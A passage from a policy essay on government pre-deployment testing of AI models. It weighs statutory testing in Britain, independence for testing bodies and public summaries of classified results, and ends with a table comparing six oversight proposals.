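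Britain has considered making pre-deployment testing a legal requirement but has not committed to it. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the voluntary system in evidence to Parliament on 8 July but said that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. He said UK AISI already had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

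Anthropic's refusal to provide Mythos 5.1 two months later weakened that argument, although one refusal does not prove that the voluntary system has failed.

Legislators would have to decide what a developer must submit for testing. eWEEK notes that a law could cover only the underlying model or also the agents built on it, with their tools and permissions. The choice matters in biology because a model that can operate specialist software or a laboratory robot may be more dangerous than the same model in a chat window. The law would probably have to let the testing body choose the tests, because any it named would soon be out of date.

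A British law would also have limited reach. Parliament could keep an untested model off the British market, but an American company could still release it elsewhere, and British users would then get new models later or not at all. Parliament could not force an American company to break an American order, such as June's export controls on Anthropic's models.

Compulsory testing would also give more power to a government with its own conflicts of interest. An official who disliked a company could delay its model, and an official who wanted to please the industry could approve a dangerous model quickly. Developers would need a way to appeal, and testers would need protection from pressure by ministers. Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1975 by separating the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, from the Transportation Department. Giving CAISI or UK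 AISI the same kind of independence would require new legislation.

### Public summaries of classified results

When testing has to stay secret, a government could publish a summary of each test and give the full report to legislators with access to classified material. The summary might include the model's name, the date and type of test, whether safeguards were on, the number of participants and how confident the testers were in the result. It would leave out the questions and answers. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, already publishes some of its classified reports with the secret parts removed.

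Publishing summaries of test results would make it harder for officials to bury an unwelcome finding or exaggerate a convenient one. The summaries would not cost much to produce, but even a brief one could show an attacker which model was the most useful. Delaying publication for a short time, with a maximum set by law, would reduce that danger.

A summary can also be more reassuring than the full report. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a best estimate just below two and said it was "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. The public statement may have been accurate, but it sounded more certain than the private one, and readers found this out only because an outsider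 had seen both versions.

Governments have also published summaries that left out caveats, with much more serious consequences. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies published a shortened version of their secret estimate of Iraq's weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the public version had omitted caveats from the secret one. Members of Congress could read the full estimate before they voted on the war, but few reportedly did.

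Legislators therefore need staff with security clearance and training in biology who can read the full reports and explain them. Someone outside the testing agency, such as an inspector general, could also compare each full report with its summary and certify that the summary is fair. Without such a check, the public would still have to trust the agency to describe its own results honestly.

### The six proposals compared

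Pooled funding with assigned evaluators has the best experimental support, because it most closely resembles what worked in Gujarat. Legal protection would be the quickest to introduce. Only a statute could stop a developer from refusing a test. A government could combine these arrangements, for example by passing a law that requires testing and pays assigned evaluators from a levy on developers.

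| Proposal | Conflict it would reduce | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federally funded research centres as assessors | One agency both sets the standard and applies it | An extra step in each review | The centres depend on government money |
| Graded audits with rules on access and independence | Developers control what auditors see and can shop for a lenient one | Skilled staff, and some risk of leaks | Auditors remain dependent if companies still choose and pay them |
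| Legal protection for independent testers | Testers fear lawsuits or losing their accounts | Little money, but careful rules to keep out bad actors | Testers still cannot see unreleased models or private results |
| Pooled funding with assigned evaluators | Evaluators hope for more work from the developer | A levy on developers and a body to manage it | Few evaluators have the necessary skills |
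| Testing required by statute | Testers need the developer's goodwill to get access | A much larger testing budget and possible delays to releases | Gives more power to a government with its own interests |
| Public summaries, with full reports for legislators | Officials can hide or exaggerate findings | Staff time, and some risk of helping attackers | A summary can mislead unless an outsider checks it against the full report |
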